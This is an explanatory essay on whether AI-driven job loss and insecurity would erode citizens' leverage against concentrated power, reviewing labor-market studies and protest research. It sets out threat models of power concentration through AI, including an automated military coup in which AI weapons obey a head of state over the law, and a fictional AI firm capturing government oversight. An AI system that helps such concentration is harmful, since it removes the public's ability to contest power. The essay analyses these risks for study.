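# Whether Job Loss and Economic Insecurity From AI Would Weaken Citizens' Ability to Resist Concentrated Power

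## The argument and its premises

Most discussion of job loss from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns who will lose work and income, and how governments might compensate them. Some economists and AI researchers also worry about the political effects. Ordinary people have restrained rulers and large employers partly by organizing, protesting and refusing to work. This takes time, money and organizations, and it works best when the rulers or employers depend on the people who refuse. These writers argue that if people lose those resources and that leverage along with their jobs, they will find it harder to resist anyone who concentrates power.

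Power concentration means that a small group can make major decisions that others cannot contest or reverse. The group may be part of a state. For example, if a president and a few generals commanded drones and targeting systems that obeyed the head of state instead of the law, they could cancel an election, and soldiers could not stop them by refusing orders. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, lists this kind of flawed command structure among the routes to an automated military coup.

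The group may also be the owners of a firm. Hadshar describes a fictional company, Apex AI, that gains power without a coup. Its systems are the first to do AI research as well as human scientists. Apex uses its lead to win three of the nine seats on a government council that directs the country's AI, and it supplies the council's security systems and advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails.

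Hadshar grants that power is already very unequal, but points out that no company today earns as much as 1 percent of world output. Unlike ordinary inequality, the concentration of power Hadshar fears would be unchecked. In *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post announcing the profile, Hadshar describes a small group with "huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else".

The argument that job loss would help to bring this about has four premises:

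1. AI makes many citizens economically insecure.
2. Insecurity reduces citizens' ability to act together.
3. Collective action is one of the checks on concentrated power.
4. Nothing else makes up for its loss.

The conclusion depends on all four premises, and some are easier to accept than others. It is easy to accept that collective action is one check among several, but the claim that nothing else would make up for its loss is much stronger, since "nothing else" covers courts, elections, rival firms, rival states and whatever AI itself might do for citizens. Even the starting premise is unsettled. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science preprint, shows that current models differ widely over which occupations and sectors are vulnerable. Most writers on the subject assert some of the premises and assume the rest.

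### From inequality to dependence

Bell and Korinek made an early version of the argument in *AI's Economic Peril* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2023) and restated it in *AI's economic peril to democracy* (Brookings Institution, March 2024). They describe a feedback loop in which AI lowers the value of human labor while the gains go to a few, so inequality rises. High inequality damages democratic institutions through elite influence, corruption, populism and public discontent. The weakened democracy is then less able to reduce inequality through progressive policy, and inequality rises again. They think a shock such as large-scale job losses to AI could greatly speed up this loop. Society might then settle into a new equilibrium with far wider income gaps and "a weakened voice for ordinary citizens".

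In this version, citizens are weakened at the end of the loop, and their discontent is one of the things that damage democracy along the way. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) describes a milder danger of the same kind, in which inequality from AI feeds the belief that politics is rigged and populist parties with anti-democratic programs exploit the grievance. Both accounts fit poorly with the premise that collective action checks power, because angry citizens may also hand power to someone. Bell and Korinek's remedies fit that premise better. They want governments to promote unions, collective bargaining and a say for workers over new technology, especially in the white-collar fields that AI is likely to disrupt, to give labor "voice and leverage".

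*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) shifted the focus of the argument from inequality to dependence. Its central claim is that economies and states serve people partly because they need people. Citizens influence institutions openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying to, because a government that wants revenue must let its people prosper, and one that wants an army must not enrage its soldiers' families. Officials can stall, and police can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second, implicit kind of influence matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

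AI would gradually remove the leverage citizens have because states and firms depend on their labor and cooperation. Tax revenue would come more from AI profits and less from wages. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the number of people whose refusal to cooperate matters. Unions would lose bargaining power once employers could use AI instead of their members, and socially harmful industries that had trouble recruiting people could use capable machines. This could happen without a conspiracy, because firms and states would each have a reason to replace humans in these roles to avoid falling behind competitors that did.

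This account does not require anyone to be economically insecure, which matters a good deal for the four premises. Under what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep substantial wealth through capital ownership, government transfers or a basic income, and may live in a booming economy, while their influence over it shrinks toward nothing. They argue from mechanisms and historical parallels, such as states that live on oil revenue, and do not measure any of this directly. The claim is hard to test because nobody has observed a rich state that has no use for its population's work.

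*Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, offers the hypothesis that the period since industrialization has been an exception. Factories brought large numbers of workers together in cities, where they could organize and strike. Modern states came to tax broad populations and ask them to fight in mass armies. Those in power therefore had more to lose when people refused to cooperate. AI could reverse this through cheap surveillance, production that needs few workers, and autonomous weapons, which the author calls the most speculative of the three. Political scientists often credit strong parties, civil society and the rule of law with protecting democracy, and the author asks what material conditions made those institutions strong. The author concedes that scholars have no single accepted theory of which industrial-era developments caused democracy.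 If people's leverage over those in power did little to produce democracy, losing it would be less of a threat to democracy.

*When The Future Doesn't Need Us* most plainly states the idea that people who do the work can in effect veto the political order by stopping. Truck drivers can halt an economy, police can stand back while a protest topples a government, and soldiers can mutiny. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar added that labor is unusually good to bargain with because a government can lock up a worker but cannot seize the worker's ability to work and use it without the worker.

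### Willingness, means and leverage

These writers use words such as voice, power and leverage loosely, which hides a distinction that much of the argument depends on. A population's capacity to resist consists of willingness, means and leverage. Willingness is the readiness to act and accept the risk. Means are the time, money, skills and organizations needed to act. Leverage is the harm people can do to those in power by withholding something they need, such as labor, taxes or obedience.

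A person can have the willingness and the means to resist a government but almost no leverage over it. Marta, an invented example, is a former accountant in a country that pays every adult a generous dividend from AI profits. She has savings, free time, a good education and many former colleagues. When the government postpones an election, she is furious, and she can write to the newspapers and march every day. But if she stopped doing everything she does, no firm would lose enough sales to notice, no office would close, and the treasury would collect as much as before.

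Tomas operates the only crane on the night shift of a small port. He earns little, owes his landlord money, sleeps through the day, belongs to no union and doesn't know the date of the postponed election. But he has leverage, because if he stays home, the ship at the quay stays loaded, the next one waits outside the harbor, and by the weekend a factory inland runs short of parts.

If the port automates the crane and Tomas receives a dividend like Marta's, his means improve. He is free of debt, has more time, and may even take up politics. But his absence no longer affects the port, so the dividend ends his insecurity without restoring his leverage. Conversely, a dock worker whose wages fall but whose crane still needs a human operator becomes poorer without becoming easier to replace.

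A hundred thousand people like Marta could still fill the streets of the capital, and clearing them would take police who agree to do it. Marta's leverage would then depend on the police being able to refuse, which is why writers who worry about lost leverage care so much about automated policing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it exerted any pressure.

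Separating the three parts shows that the four premises cover only the first of two routes from job loss to concentrated power. In the first, job loss makes people insecure, and insecurity reduces their willingness and means to resist. In the second, AI makes their work unnecessary, so they lose leverage even if they remain financially secure. The two are easy to confuse because a layoff often does both at once. Kulveit and colleagues and the essays on citizen leverage mainly defend the second route. Evidence that insecure people protest more than secure ones would do little damage to their argument, but it would seriously weaken the premise that insecurity reduces people's ability to act together.

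### Two hypotheses about hardship

Social scientists have two rival expectations about what hardship does to political activity.

The withdrawal hypothesis is the claim that economic disadvantage reduces political participation by leaving people with fewer resources and less confidence. On this view, a worker who has lost a steady job would spend time and money finding another, and would come to doubt that politics could change anything.

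The mobilization hypothesis is that economic disadvantage increases political participation by creating grievances. On this view, a worker who loses a job has a new reason to protest and very likely someone to blame.

Only the withdrawal hypothesis supports the premise about insecurity, and some of the most prominent forecasts about AI predict that insecurity will mobilize people instead. The essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, for instance, predicts that voters will be furious at being shut out of a booming economy and may prevent the boom from happening.

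Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, turn a version of this expectation into a formal model. Each worker in a position to revolt chooses between a wage *w* and joining the revolt. Joining carries a cost *c*, and brings a benefit *b* if enough others join for the revolt to succeed. A worker who puts the chance of success at *p* should therefore join when *pb* − *c* is greater than *w*, which is the same as

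*p* > (*w* + *c*) / *b*.

The benefit *b* grows with the returns to capital per worker, because a successful revolt confiscates those returns and shares them out. Automation shifts national income from wages to capital, so *b* rises relative to *w* and workers become willing to revolt at a lower chance of success. In an invented example with a wage of 4, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 10, a worker needs to believe the revolt has at least a 50% chance of succeeding. If the wage falls to 3 and the benefit rises to 16, a 25% chance is enough.

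Individual firms ignore the effect of their own automation on the risk of revolt, so together they automate more than capital owners as a group would like. Acemoglu and colleagues then consider a state run for capital owners, which could slow automation, pay workers off through taxes and public goods, or repress them. Paying workers off costs more as automation spreads, while repression costs a fixed share of output. As capital accumulates, the state therefore tends toward repression, unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. If the society starts as a democracy, the growing capital stock gives owners a reason to back a coup.

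In the model, insecurity makes workers more willing to rise up, contrary to the premise that it quiets people. Power still becomes concentrated, because the state arms itself in response. Evidence that hardship rouses people may therefore not be enough to defeat the larger argument.

The model by Acemoglu and colleagues is theoretical, and its results depend on its assumptions about costs. It assumes that potential rebels are a tiny part of the workforce, so their absence from work barely affects production, and that the regime's underlying strength does not depend on how much labor the economy has automated. It models workers' willingness to revolt in detail but leaves out the leverage of a strike. If automation also made the regime harder to overthrow, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, revolts might become rarer even as more workers wanted one.

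### What might make up for the loss

The premise that nothing else would fill the gap deserves more attention than it has received. One reply is that a healthy state could restrain an economy that no longer needs workers, because institutions check each other. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this shifts the burden to the state. A government that hands out the wealth from AI protects people from the market, but it also gains economic leverage over them just as it stops depending on their taxes.

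Hadshar takes the possible substitutes more seriously. Competition among AI companies might spread the best systems widely. AI might also make it much easier for large numbers of people to find one another and push for shared interests, which could make the majority more powerful than ever. Summerfield and colleagues likewise expect that AI could summarize the opinions of thousands of citizens for their governments. Almost everyone, including most of today's powerful, would lose if a handful of people took control, so an unusually broad coalition has a reason to prevent it.

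Against this, Hadshar sketches a country in which elections continue but matter very little. Small circles within the parties pick the candidates with the help of biased AI systems from the big technology companies. Nobody has a job, and whoever promises the best handouts wins, while oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment out of view. Foreign competition, which helped bring down Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, would also no longer limit those in power if one power came to dominate the world. Some proposed safeguards reduce one danger but increase another. Government oversight of AI laboratories, for example, makes a company coup less likely but gives officials more power to abuse.

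Another possible source of refusal is the AI systems themselves. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a *California Law Review* article, discusses a passage in the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Under that passage, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. If such systems replaced soldiers and clerks and behaved as intended, some of the power to refuse would remain, but the people who used to hold those jobs would no longer have it. The developer decides whether a model is disposed to refuse and whether the next model keeps that disposition, and a government that trains its own military systems can leave it out.

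## Kinds of economic insecurity, and what AI has done to each so far

The argument's first premise is that AI makes many citizens economically insecure, which can describe at least five conditions. People may fear losing a job, hold a job they could easily lose, have just lost one, have searched for one for many months, or have too little income to live on. A person can experience any one of these without the others, and they do not all affect protest in the same way.

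Ruth, an invented example, goes through all five kinds of insecurity. She is 38 and examines claims for an insurance company in Ohio. In January she has a permanent job but begins to worry when she hears that the company is testing an AI system that reads claims. In June the company moves her team to six-month contracts at the same pay. In December it does not renew her contract. The following July she is still applying for jobs and her unemployment benefits have run out, and by October she cannot pay her rent.

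Other people skip stages. A colleague who left at the first rumor for a steady supermarket job at half the salary would go from fear to hardship without any unemployment in between. A well-paid freelance programmer may be precarious for years without ever being short of money.

### Fear of losing a job

Employment statistics don't measure worries like Ruth's in January, so researchers ask people about them in surveys. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* reports that many people fear AI may take their jobs, while a majority seems optimistic about AI's overall impact, and that responses differ between generations and with how the survey is framed.

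Few workers have yet suffered the job loss they fear from AI. In the summer of 2026, Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had the polling firm YouGov ask 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3 percent said yes, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 6 percent said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion or other advancement.

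People may also blame AI for economic problems caused mainly by something else. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes graduates who blame AI for a difficult job market, which the Harvard economist David Deming attributes more to remote work. Even if these graduates are wrong about the cause, they may act on their belief.

### Precarity

Ruth's six-month contract makes her work precarious, but she is no poorer. One official measure of precarity counts people who work part time because their employer cut their hours or because they could not find full-time work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put this group at 4.5 million Americans in November 2026, 384,000 fewer than in October. The count does not separate AI from other causes, and it would not include Ruth, because she still works full time.

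In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that since late 2022 firms had cut permanent hires of young people most in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the tasks (*Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France). Firms were also ending fewer contracts, and heavy users of AI did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. So people who already had a permanent contract seem to have kept it, while newcomers found one harder to get. Newcomers become precarious if they take temporary work instead, but not if they find permanent work in another occupation.

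Freelancers' work is already insecure because clients can stop hiring them without having to dismiss them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study which found that writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2 percent, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent, within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study it cites found that demand for freelance machine learning programming rose by 24 percent.

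### Losing a job

The best-known count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It adds up the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put the total for January to November 2026 at 692,510, down 41 percent from a year earlier. Employers attributed 142,393 of those cuts (21 percent) to AI, 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025, according to a Chinese summary of the firm's data, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). In November alone they attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, more than sixteen times October's number.

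These figures are based on what employers say. A company may prefer to attribute cuts to AI when they were caused by weak sales, and a company that replaces staff with software does not have to announce it. The figures also include plans that may take years to carry out. For example, Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

The 3 percent in Dixon's survey would be about 4.9 million of the 163.6 million employed Americans, more than twenty times the 214,218 cuts that employers have blamed on AI since Challenger began tracking them in 2023. Small firms rarely announce layoffs, which would make Challenger's count too low. But 3 percent of Dixon's sample is fewer than forty people, and each of them had to guess why an employer let them go.

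Neither number is large enough to move the national statistics. A wave of layoffs would raise the number of Americans who had been jobless for less than five weeks, but that number fell by 623,000 over the year to November 2026, to 1.9 million. California may be an exception. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to follow AI-related job loss there, and economists who have studied its results see suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in occupations exposed to AI.

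### Jobs that young people do not get

Ruth's company stopped hiring trainees a year before it changed her contract. Layoff counts don't include the graduate who would have taken the next trainee post, but the strongest evidence that AI is already affecting employment concerns people in that position.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analyzed ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or help with, and split them into five equal groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent below where it would have been had it kept pace with the other three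 groups, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Firms were hiring fewer young people, but the young workers they already had were no more likely than before to leave or lose their jobs.

Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and more people worked from home. To test whether changes like these explained their findings, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, then repeated the comparison while holding other characteristics of the occupations constant.

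| Characteristic held constant | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains only a little. Controlling for education halves it, and controlling for all three leaves a gap that is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect of education is hard to interpret because AI is best at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach. The education control could be capturing a rival cause, such as a general slump in graduate jobs, or it could be capturing the way AI itself causes the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave this open and do not present their numbers as causal estimates.

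Others object that the decline began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Deming dates the drop in junior hiring to about six months before ChatGPT's release, and *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes a similar argument. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Interest rates would also not predict their finding that employment is falling where people use AI to automate tasks but flat or rising where people use it as an aid.

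The strongest recent finding of little effect comes from Fairlie and Wu (2026), *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They used the government's monthly household survey to test whether unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 jumped in summer 2026, which they thought might be the first summer when enough employers used AI for an effect to show. Graduates' unemployment always rises in summer, by nearly two percentage points, so they compared June to August 2026 with the previous four summers. They also compared these graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees, since higher interest rates would probably hurt those groups too. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike, and it did not rise significantly relative to either group. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not looked recently did not change the result.

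The two findings are compatible. If a graduate who hoped to become a programmer takes a job in a hospital's admissions office instead, employment of young people in exposed occupations falls by one and unemployment does not change. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent. The household survey also covers few recent graduates, so a modest rise in their unemployment could go undetected. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people for some kinds of office work, but the size of the reduction is uncertain, and many of them have found other work.

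Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their AI use and linked the answers to official pay records. Workers who took up chatbots earned about the same as comparable workers who did not, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The records stop in December 2024, so they don't show any later effects. Comparing users with non-users in the same occupation would also miss a fall in demand that hurt both groups.

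### Staying out of work

In November 2026, 1.9 million people in the United States were long-term unemployed, meaning they had been jobless for at least 27 weeks. They made up 28 percent of the unemployed. That share is not by itself evidence about AI's effects, but several economists at regional Federal Reserve banks have found that AI may be lengthening unemployment more than it is causing layoffs.

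*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not leaving or losing jobs any faster than others.

*Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) compares people who had almost always had a job with people whose work history was more broken. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the rate at which people found work after losing a job fell by 13 percentage points for the first group and 2 for the second. In the Great Recession, the rates fell by 19 and 10 points, so the recent pattern does not look like an ordinary downturn.

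They used this contrast to separate AI from the general slowdown. If every group's chances fell together, as they would with high interest rates, they attributed the drop to the slowdown. If only steadily employed people in exposed occupations saw their chances fall, they attributed it to a structural change, probably due to AI. *Aggregate or Structural?*, also by Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), estimates that workers in exposed occupations account for at most a third of the decline since mid-2023 in the rate at which people leave unemployment, and workers in less exposed occupations for about half. The method would also attribute to AI any other problem that hit experienced office workers after 2023, so the third is better read as an upper limit.

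Their results are hard to reconcile with the evidence on young people, because new entrants' chances of finding work fell less than those of people who had lost or left a job. One possible reason is that the two groups now compete for entry-level jobs. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites data from the job site Indeed showing that people with at least ten years' experience sent 30 percent of applications for these jobs in May 2026.

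The headline unemployment rate can hide all this. It fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent in the year to November 2026 because about a million people left the labor force, while the number of people with jobs hardly changed. If Ruth gave up applying, she would stop counting as unemployed after four weeks and might be counted among the 5.5 million people who want a job but are not in the labor force.

### Hardship

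Hardship depends on income, savings, rent and who else in the household earns. None of the employment studies measures it directly, so the evidence has to come from data on pay.

In late 2026, the average American worker's pay was rising more slowly than prices. Hourly earnings rose 3.0 percent over the year to November, while annual inflation reached 3.8 percent in October (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). It is doubtful that AI contributed to this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had changed how many people they employed but not base pay, and the Danish study found no effect on earnings.

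*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, found the opposite pattern. In occupations whose tasks people often bring to Anthropic's Claude models, real wage growth declined 6.7 percent after 2023, with no detectable change in employment. The decline was 24.3 percent for service workers, and top earners saw no significant effect. The result for service workers is surprisingly large, since most models rank them low in exposure to AI, and I would want to see another team reproduce it.

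Pay in exposed occupations grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023, but *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) finds that more than half of the difference predates ChatGPT, which is a reason for caution about all such wage findings.

### Why estimates of exposure disagree

Nearly all of these studies depend on a score for how exposed each occupation is to AI, and the scores conflict. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly use scores from a language model that rated written descriptions of each occupation's tasks. Borovičková and Macaluso measure how much those tasks overlap with the text of AI patents. Edlich and Slok count what people ask a chatbot to do.

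Ruth's old job could score differently on each measure. A model given the task "compare the claim with the policy" may rate it as easy to automate. The patent score depends on whether inventors have filed patents for such work. The usage score could be low if insurers run their own software and their staff never open a public chatbot.

Estimates of which occupations are most exposed to AI also depend on the method used. The patent-based method ranks programmers, financial analysts and engineers high, and construction and food service workers low. Usage data from Anthropic also suggest high exposure in teaching, coaching and advising, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). The paper compares seven sets of predictions and attributes their differences to researchers' assumptions and methods.

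A high score does not mean jobs will disappear, either. If AI makes a service cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that firms need more people. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* suggests that conflicting forecasts may be one reason public opinion about AI is unsettled.

### Forecasts of displacement

Forecasts differ even more than the scores do. Fairlie and Wu cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. They also cite Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said he had expected more displacement by now than has occurred.

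In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* describes three scenarios for AI's economic effects that Anthropic published in 2026. In the mildest, AI adds about as much to growth as the internet did. In the most extreme, nearly one in five knowledge workers is out of a job by 2030, and labor's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent. The magazine points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to investors, who would profit if AI did a great deal of human work.

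The model in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, a paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, predicts a long-run employment loss of 23 percent, half of it within five years. The model also allows an outcome in which firms do not adopt AI, and another in which AI drives continuing growth with little effect on employment. Under plausible changes to the model's assumptions, it is unclear which of the three outcomes an economy would reach.

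A fall in labor's share of income would affect the distribution of power even if most people kept their jobs. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* links the cost of training and running AI to greater concentration of capital, which gives technology firms more reason to seek influence over their regulators.

### Features of an AI shock that matter for politics

The speed of job loss affects how many people share a grievance at the same time. When an occupation shrinks over several decades, much of the decline can come through retirement. In the San Francisco model, employment falls by more than a tenth in five years, which would leave little time for that. Change so far has been much slower, with a gap for young workers widening by four percentage points in a year while national unemployment fell.

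AI may also affect educated workers first, and they usually bring more money, skills and contacts to politics. Models of exposure to AI since 2020 have tended to score better-paid occupations higher. *New report claims older, more educated tech workers* (Hale, 2026) reports that AI-related unemployment in California falls disproportionately on senior, educated technology workers. Nationally, though, graduates over 25 had the lowest unemployment rate of any educational group in November 2026, at 2.4 percent, down from 2.9 percent a year earlier.

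The length of unemployment matters because Ruth, in her first month without work, still has savings and former colleagues who answer her calls. It also affects how many people are out of work at once. If 100 people lose their jobs every month and each takes three months to find another, about 300 are unemployed at any time. If each takes nine months, about 900 are, with no increase in layoffs. Kaymak and the Richmond economists have found this kind of change on a smaller scale.

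Job losses that fall on one industry or town are easier to see than losses spread across a country. Technology firms announced 26 percent of American job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, and California employers announced 20 percent. The cuts spread in November, when consumer goods makers announced the most, Ohio led the states, and insurers announced their highest monthly total on record.

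A hiring slowdown scatters the people it affects more than a layoff does. When an insurer dismisses 300 claims examiners, they know one another, who dismissed them and when. If the insurer instead stops recruiting trainees, several hundred applicants each receive a rejection or no reply, and none can tell whether software replaced the job.

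## Free time and personal obligations

When the insurance company let Ruth's contract lapse, she lost her salary and gained about forty free hours a week. The argument's second premise, that insecurity reduces citizens' ability to act together, depends on the lost salary. Sociologists who study protest have paid a good deal of attention to free time. One of their main concepts, biographical availability, implies that losing a job should make a person freer to protest, contrary to the premise.

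### Freedom Summer

In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), the sociologist Doug McAdam used the term "biographical availability" for a person's freedom from constraints, such as a full-time job, marriage and children, that would make joining a movement more costly or risky. Costs are the time, money and energy an activity takes, and risks are the legal, social or physical dangers people expect from it. Stuffing envelopes for a campaign every Saturday for a year has a high cost and almost no risk, while blocking a highway for ten minutes takes little time but may lead to jail. Cost and risk often rise together, however. *High- and Low-Risk Activism* (Gundelach and Toubøl, 2019) cites an earlier study that found a high correlation between them in Sanctuary, an organization in the American movement for peace in Central America.

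Employees have fewer free hours than people without jobs, and may lose pay or anger a supervisor by protesting. A layoff removes both constraints, so on this reasoning large-scale displacement would produce many potential protesters.

McAdam tested the idea on a campaign where the demands on participants and the risks were both extreme. In the summer of 1964 the Student Non-Violent Coordinating Committee, a civil rights organization, took more than a thousand volunteers, mostly white students from northern colleges, to Mississippi to register voters and run improvised schools. Within ten days local segregationists had murdered three participants, and dozens more later endured beatings and arrests, according to a Publishers Weekly review of McAdam's book *Freedom Summer*. McAdam compared the applications of 720 people who went with those of 241 who applied but did not go.

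Applicants with full-time jobs were more likely to go than those without, and married applicants were more likely to go than single ones, even though constraints should have mattered here if they matter anywhere. Those who went also belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work before, and had closer ties to other participants than those who did not.

Later studies had similarly surprising results. *Rethinking Recruitment to High-Risk/Cost Activism* (Nepstad and Smith, 1999) found that, among Americans who applied to join harvest brigades in Nicaragua in the 1980s, those with the least flexible jobs were the most likely to go. Among members of the Sanctuary movement, the unemployed were no more likely than full-time workers to take on costly or risky activism.

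All these studies covered only people who had already applied or joined, which could produce the pattern by itself. Suppose 1,000 students and 1,000 full-time workers hear about a project like Freedom Summer. The students have few constraints, so 100 apply and 70 go. Only 20 workers apply, because most would lose their jobs if they left for the summer. Those 20 must be very determined, and 17 go. Workers who apply are then more likely to go than students who apply (85 percent against 70), even though workers overall are only about a quarter as likely to go as students. McAdam recognized this possibility but had no data on people who never applied. The applicants were, however, considerably freer of constraints than ordinary Americans.

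### Willingness and the step to action

*A two-stage model for a two-stage process* (Beyerlein and Hipp, 2006) tested this explanation on people who had not volunteered for anything. It used 1,332 adults' answers to the 1996 General Social Survey, a nationally representative American survey. Respondents said whether they would join a march or demonstration against a government action they strongly opposed, and whether they had joined one in the past five years. About 9 percent had.

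Few people who said they would not march had marched in the previous five years. The share was under 1 percent among those who said they definitely would not and 3 percent among those who probably would not. It was 13 percent among those who said they probably would and 23 percent among those who definitely would, so even among the most willing, more than three quarters had not marched.

Beyerlein and Hipp estimated two equations together:

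willingness = *A* × constraints + other characteristics

protest = *B* × willingness + *C* × constraints + other characteristics

*A* is the effect of constraints on willingness. *C* is their effect on whether equally willing people act. The other characteristics include education, income, race and political views. The table gives the estimates for employment, relative to students. The standard error, in brackets, indicates how far an estimate could be off by chance.

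| Main activity | Effect on willingness (*A*) | Effect on protest at equal willingness (*C*) |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time work | −0.486 (0.205) | 0.915 (0.535) |
| Part-time work | −0.519 (0.225) | 0.766 (0.540) |
| Laid off | −0.297 (0.294) | 0.805 (0.707) |
| Keeping house | −0.481 (0.228) | 0.702 (0.567) |
| Retired | −0.624 (0.241) | 0.662 (0.632) |

Beyerlein and Hipp estimated how much a full-time job reduces protest by making people less willing to protest. They multiplied the coefficient for the job's effect on willingness (−0.486) by the coefficient for the effect of willingness on protest (0.584), which gives −0.284. This result is on the model's own scale, not in percentage points. For someone with a 9 percent chance of having marched, the survey average, a drop of 0.284 would lower that chance to roughly 5 percent.

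They concluded that constraints make fewer people willing to take part but have no further effect, since none of the *C* estimates for employment differs reliably from zero. This would explain McAdam's surprise, because Freedom Summer applicants were already willing.

The conclusion is weaker for jobs than it looks. People who kept house had no employer to fear, yet they were almost as unwilling to protest as full-time workers. Students may be unusual, and the sample had only about 37 of them. The *C* estimate for full-time work is also three times as large as the indirect effect and has the opposite sign. It falls just short of statistical significance, but taken at face value it would mean that full-time workers had protested more than students overall. The survey also matched people's jobs in 1996 with marches they might have joined in 1991, when some of them were doing something else.

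The sample included about 27 laid-off people. Their estimated willingness to march (−0.297) fell between that of full-time workers and students, as biographical availability predicts. But the margin of error runs from about −0.87 to 0.28, so laid-off people could have been much less willing to march than full-time workers or more willing than students. The result therefore gives no real support to either biographical availability or the second premise.

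The evidence on marriage is firmer. In the model, single people had a 27.5 percent chance of being very willing to protest, compared with 16 percent for married people. When Beyerlein and Hipp analyzed men and women separately, they found this difference only among women. Wives in two-earner couples with children were particularly unwilling to protest, which Beyerlein and Hipp attribute to the housework and childcare that wives do on top of paid work. A layoff ends the paid work but not the housework or childcare.

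### Protest during the pandemic

A survey with 27 laid-off people cannot settle the question, but the pandemic put far more Americans out of work. Unemployment reached 14.8 percent in April 2020, the highest since records began in 1948, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Rates During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021). An estimated 15 to 26 million Americans joined protests that summer after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on May 25. Many may have come because they had no work to go to.

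*Who Protests, What Do They Protest, and Why?* (Chenoweth, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) found little sign of this in an online survey of about 5,000 Americans from late that summer. Among people who had attended a Black Lives Matter protest, 73 percent were still working in person, compared with 35 percent of people who had attended no protest. People who had stopped working because of the pandemic were 1 percentage point less likely to attend than in-person workers who were similar in age, income, politics and other respects. The standard error was 3 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 7 points lower to 5 points higher, a wide range given that only about 8 percent of the sample attended. Roughly a hundred people in the sample had stopped working, and only about 30 percent of the people invited to take the survey did so.

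People who had switched to working from home were 7 percentage points less likely to attend protests than those working in person. Chenoweth and colleagues suggest that in-person workers were already exposed to the virus, so joining a crowd added little to their risk. In McAdam's terms, working in person left people less time to protest but lowered the extra risk of doing so.

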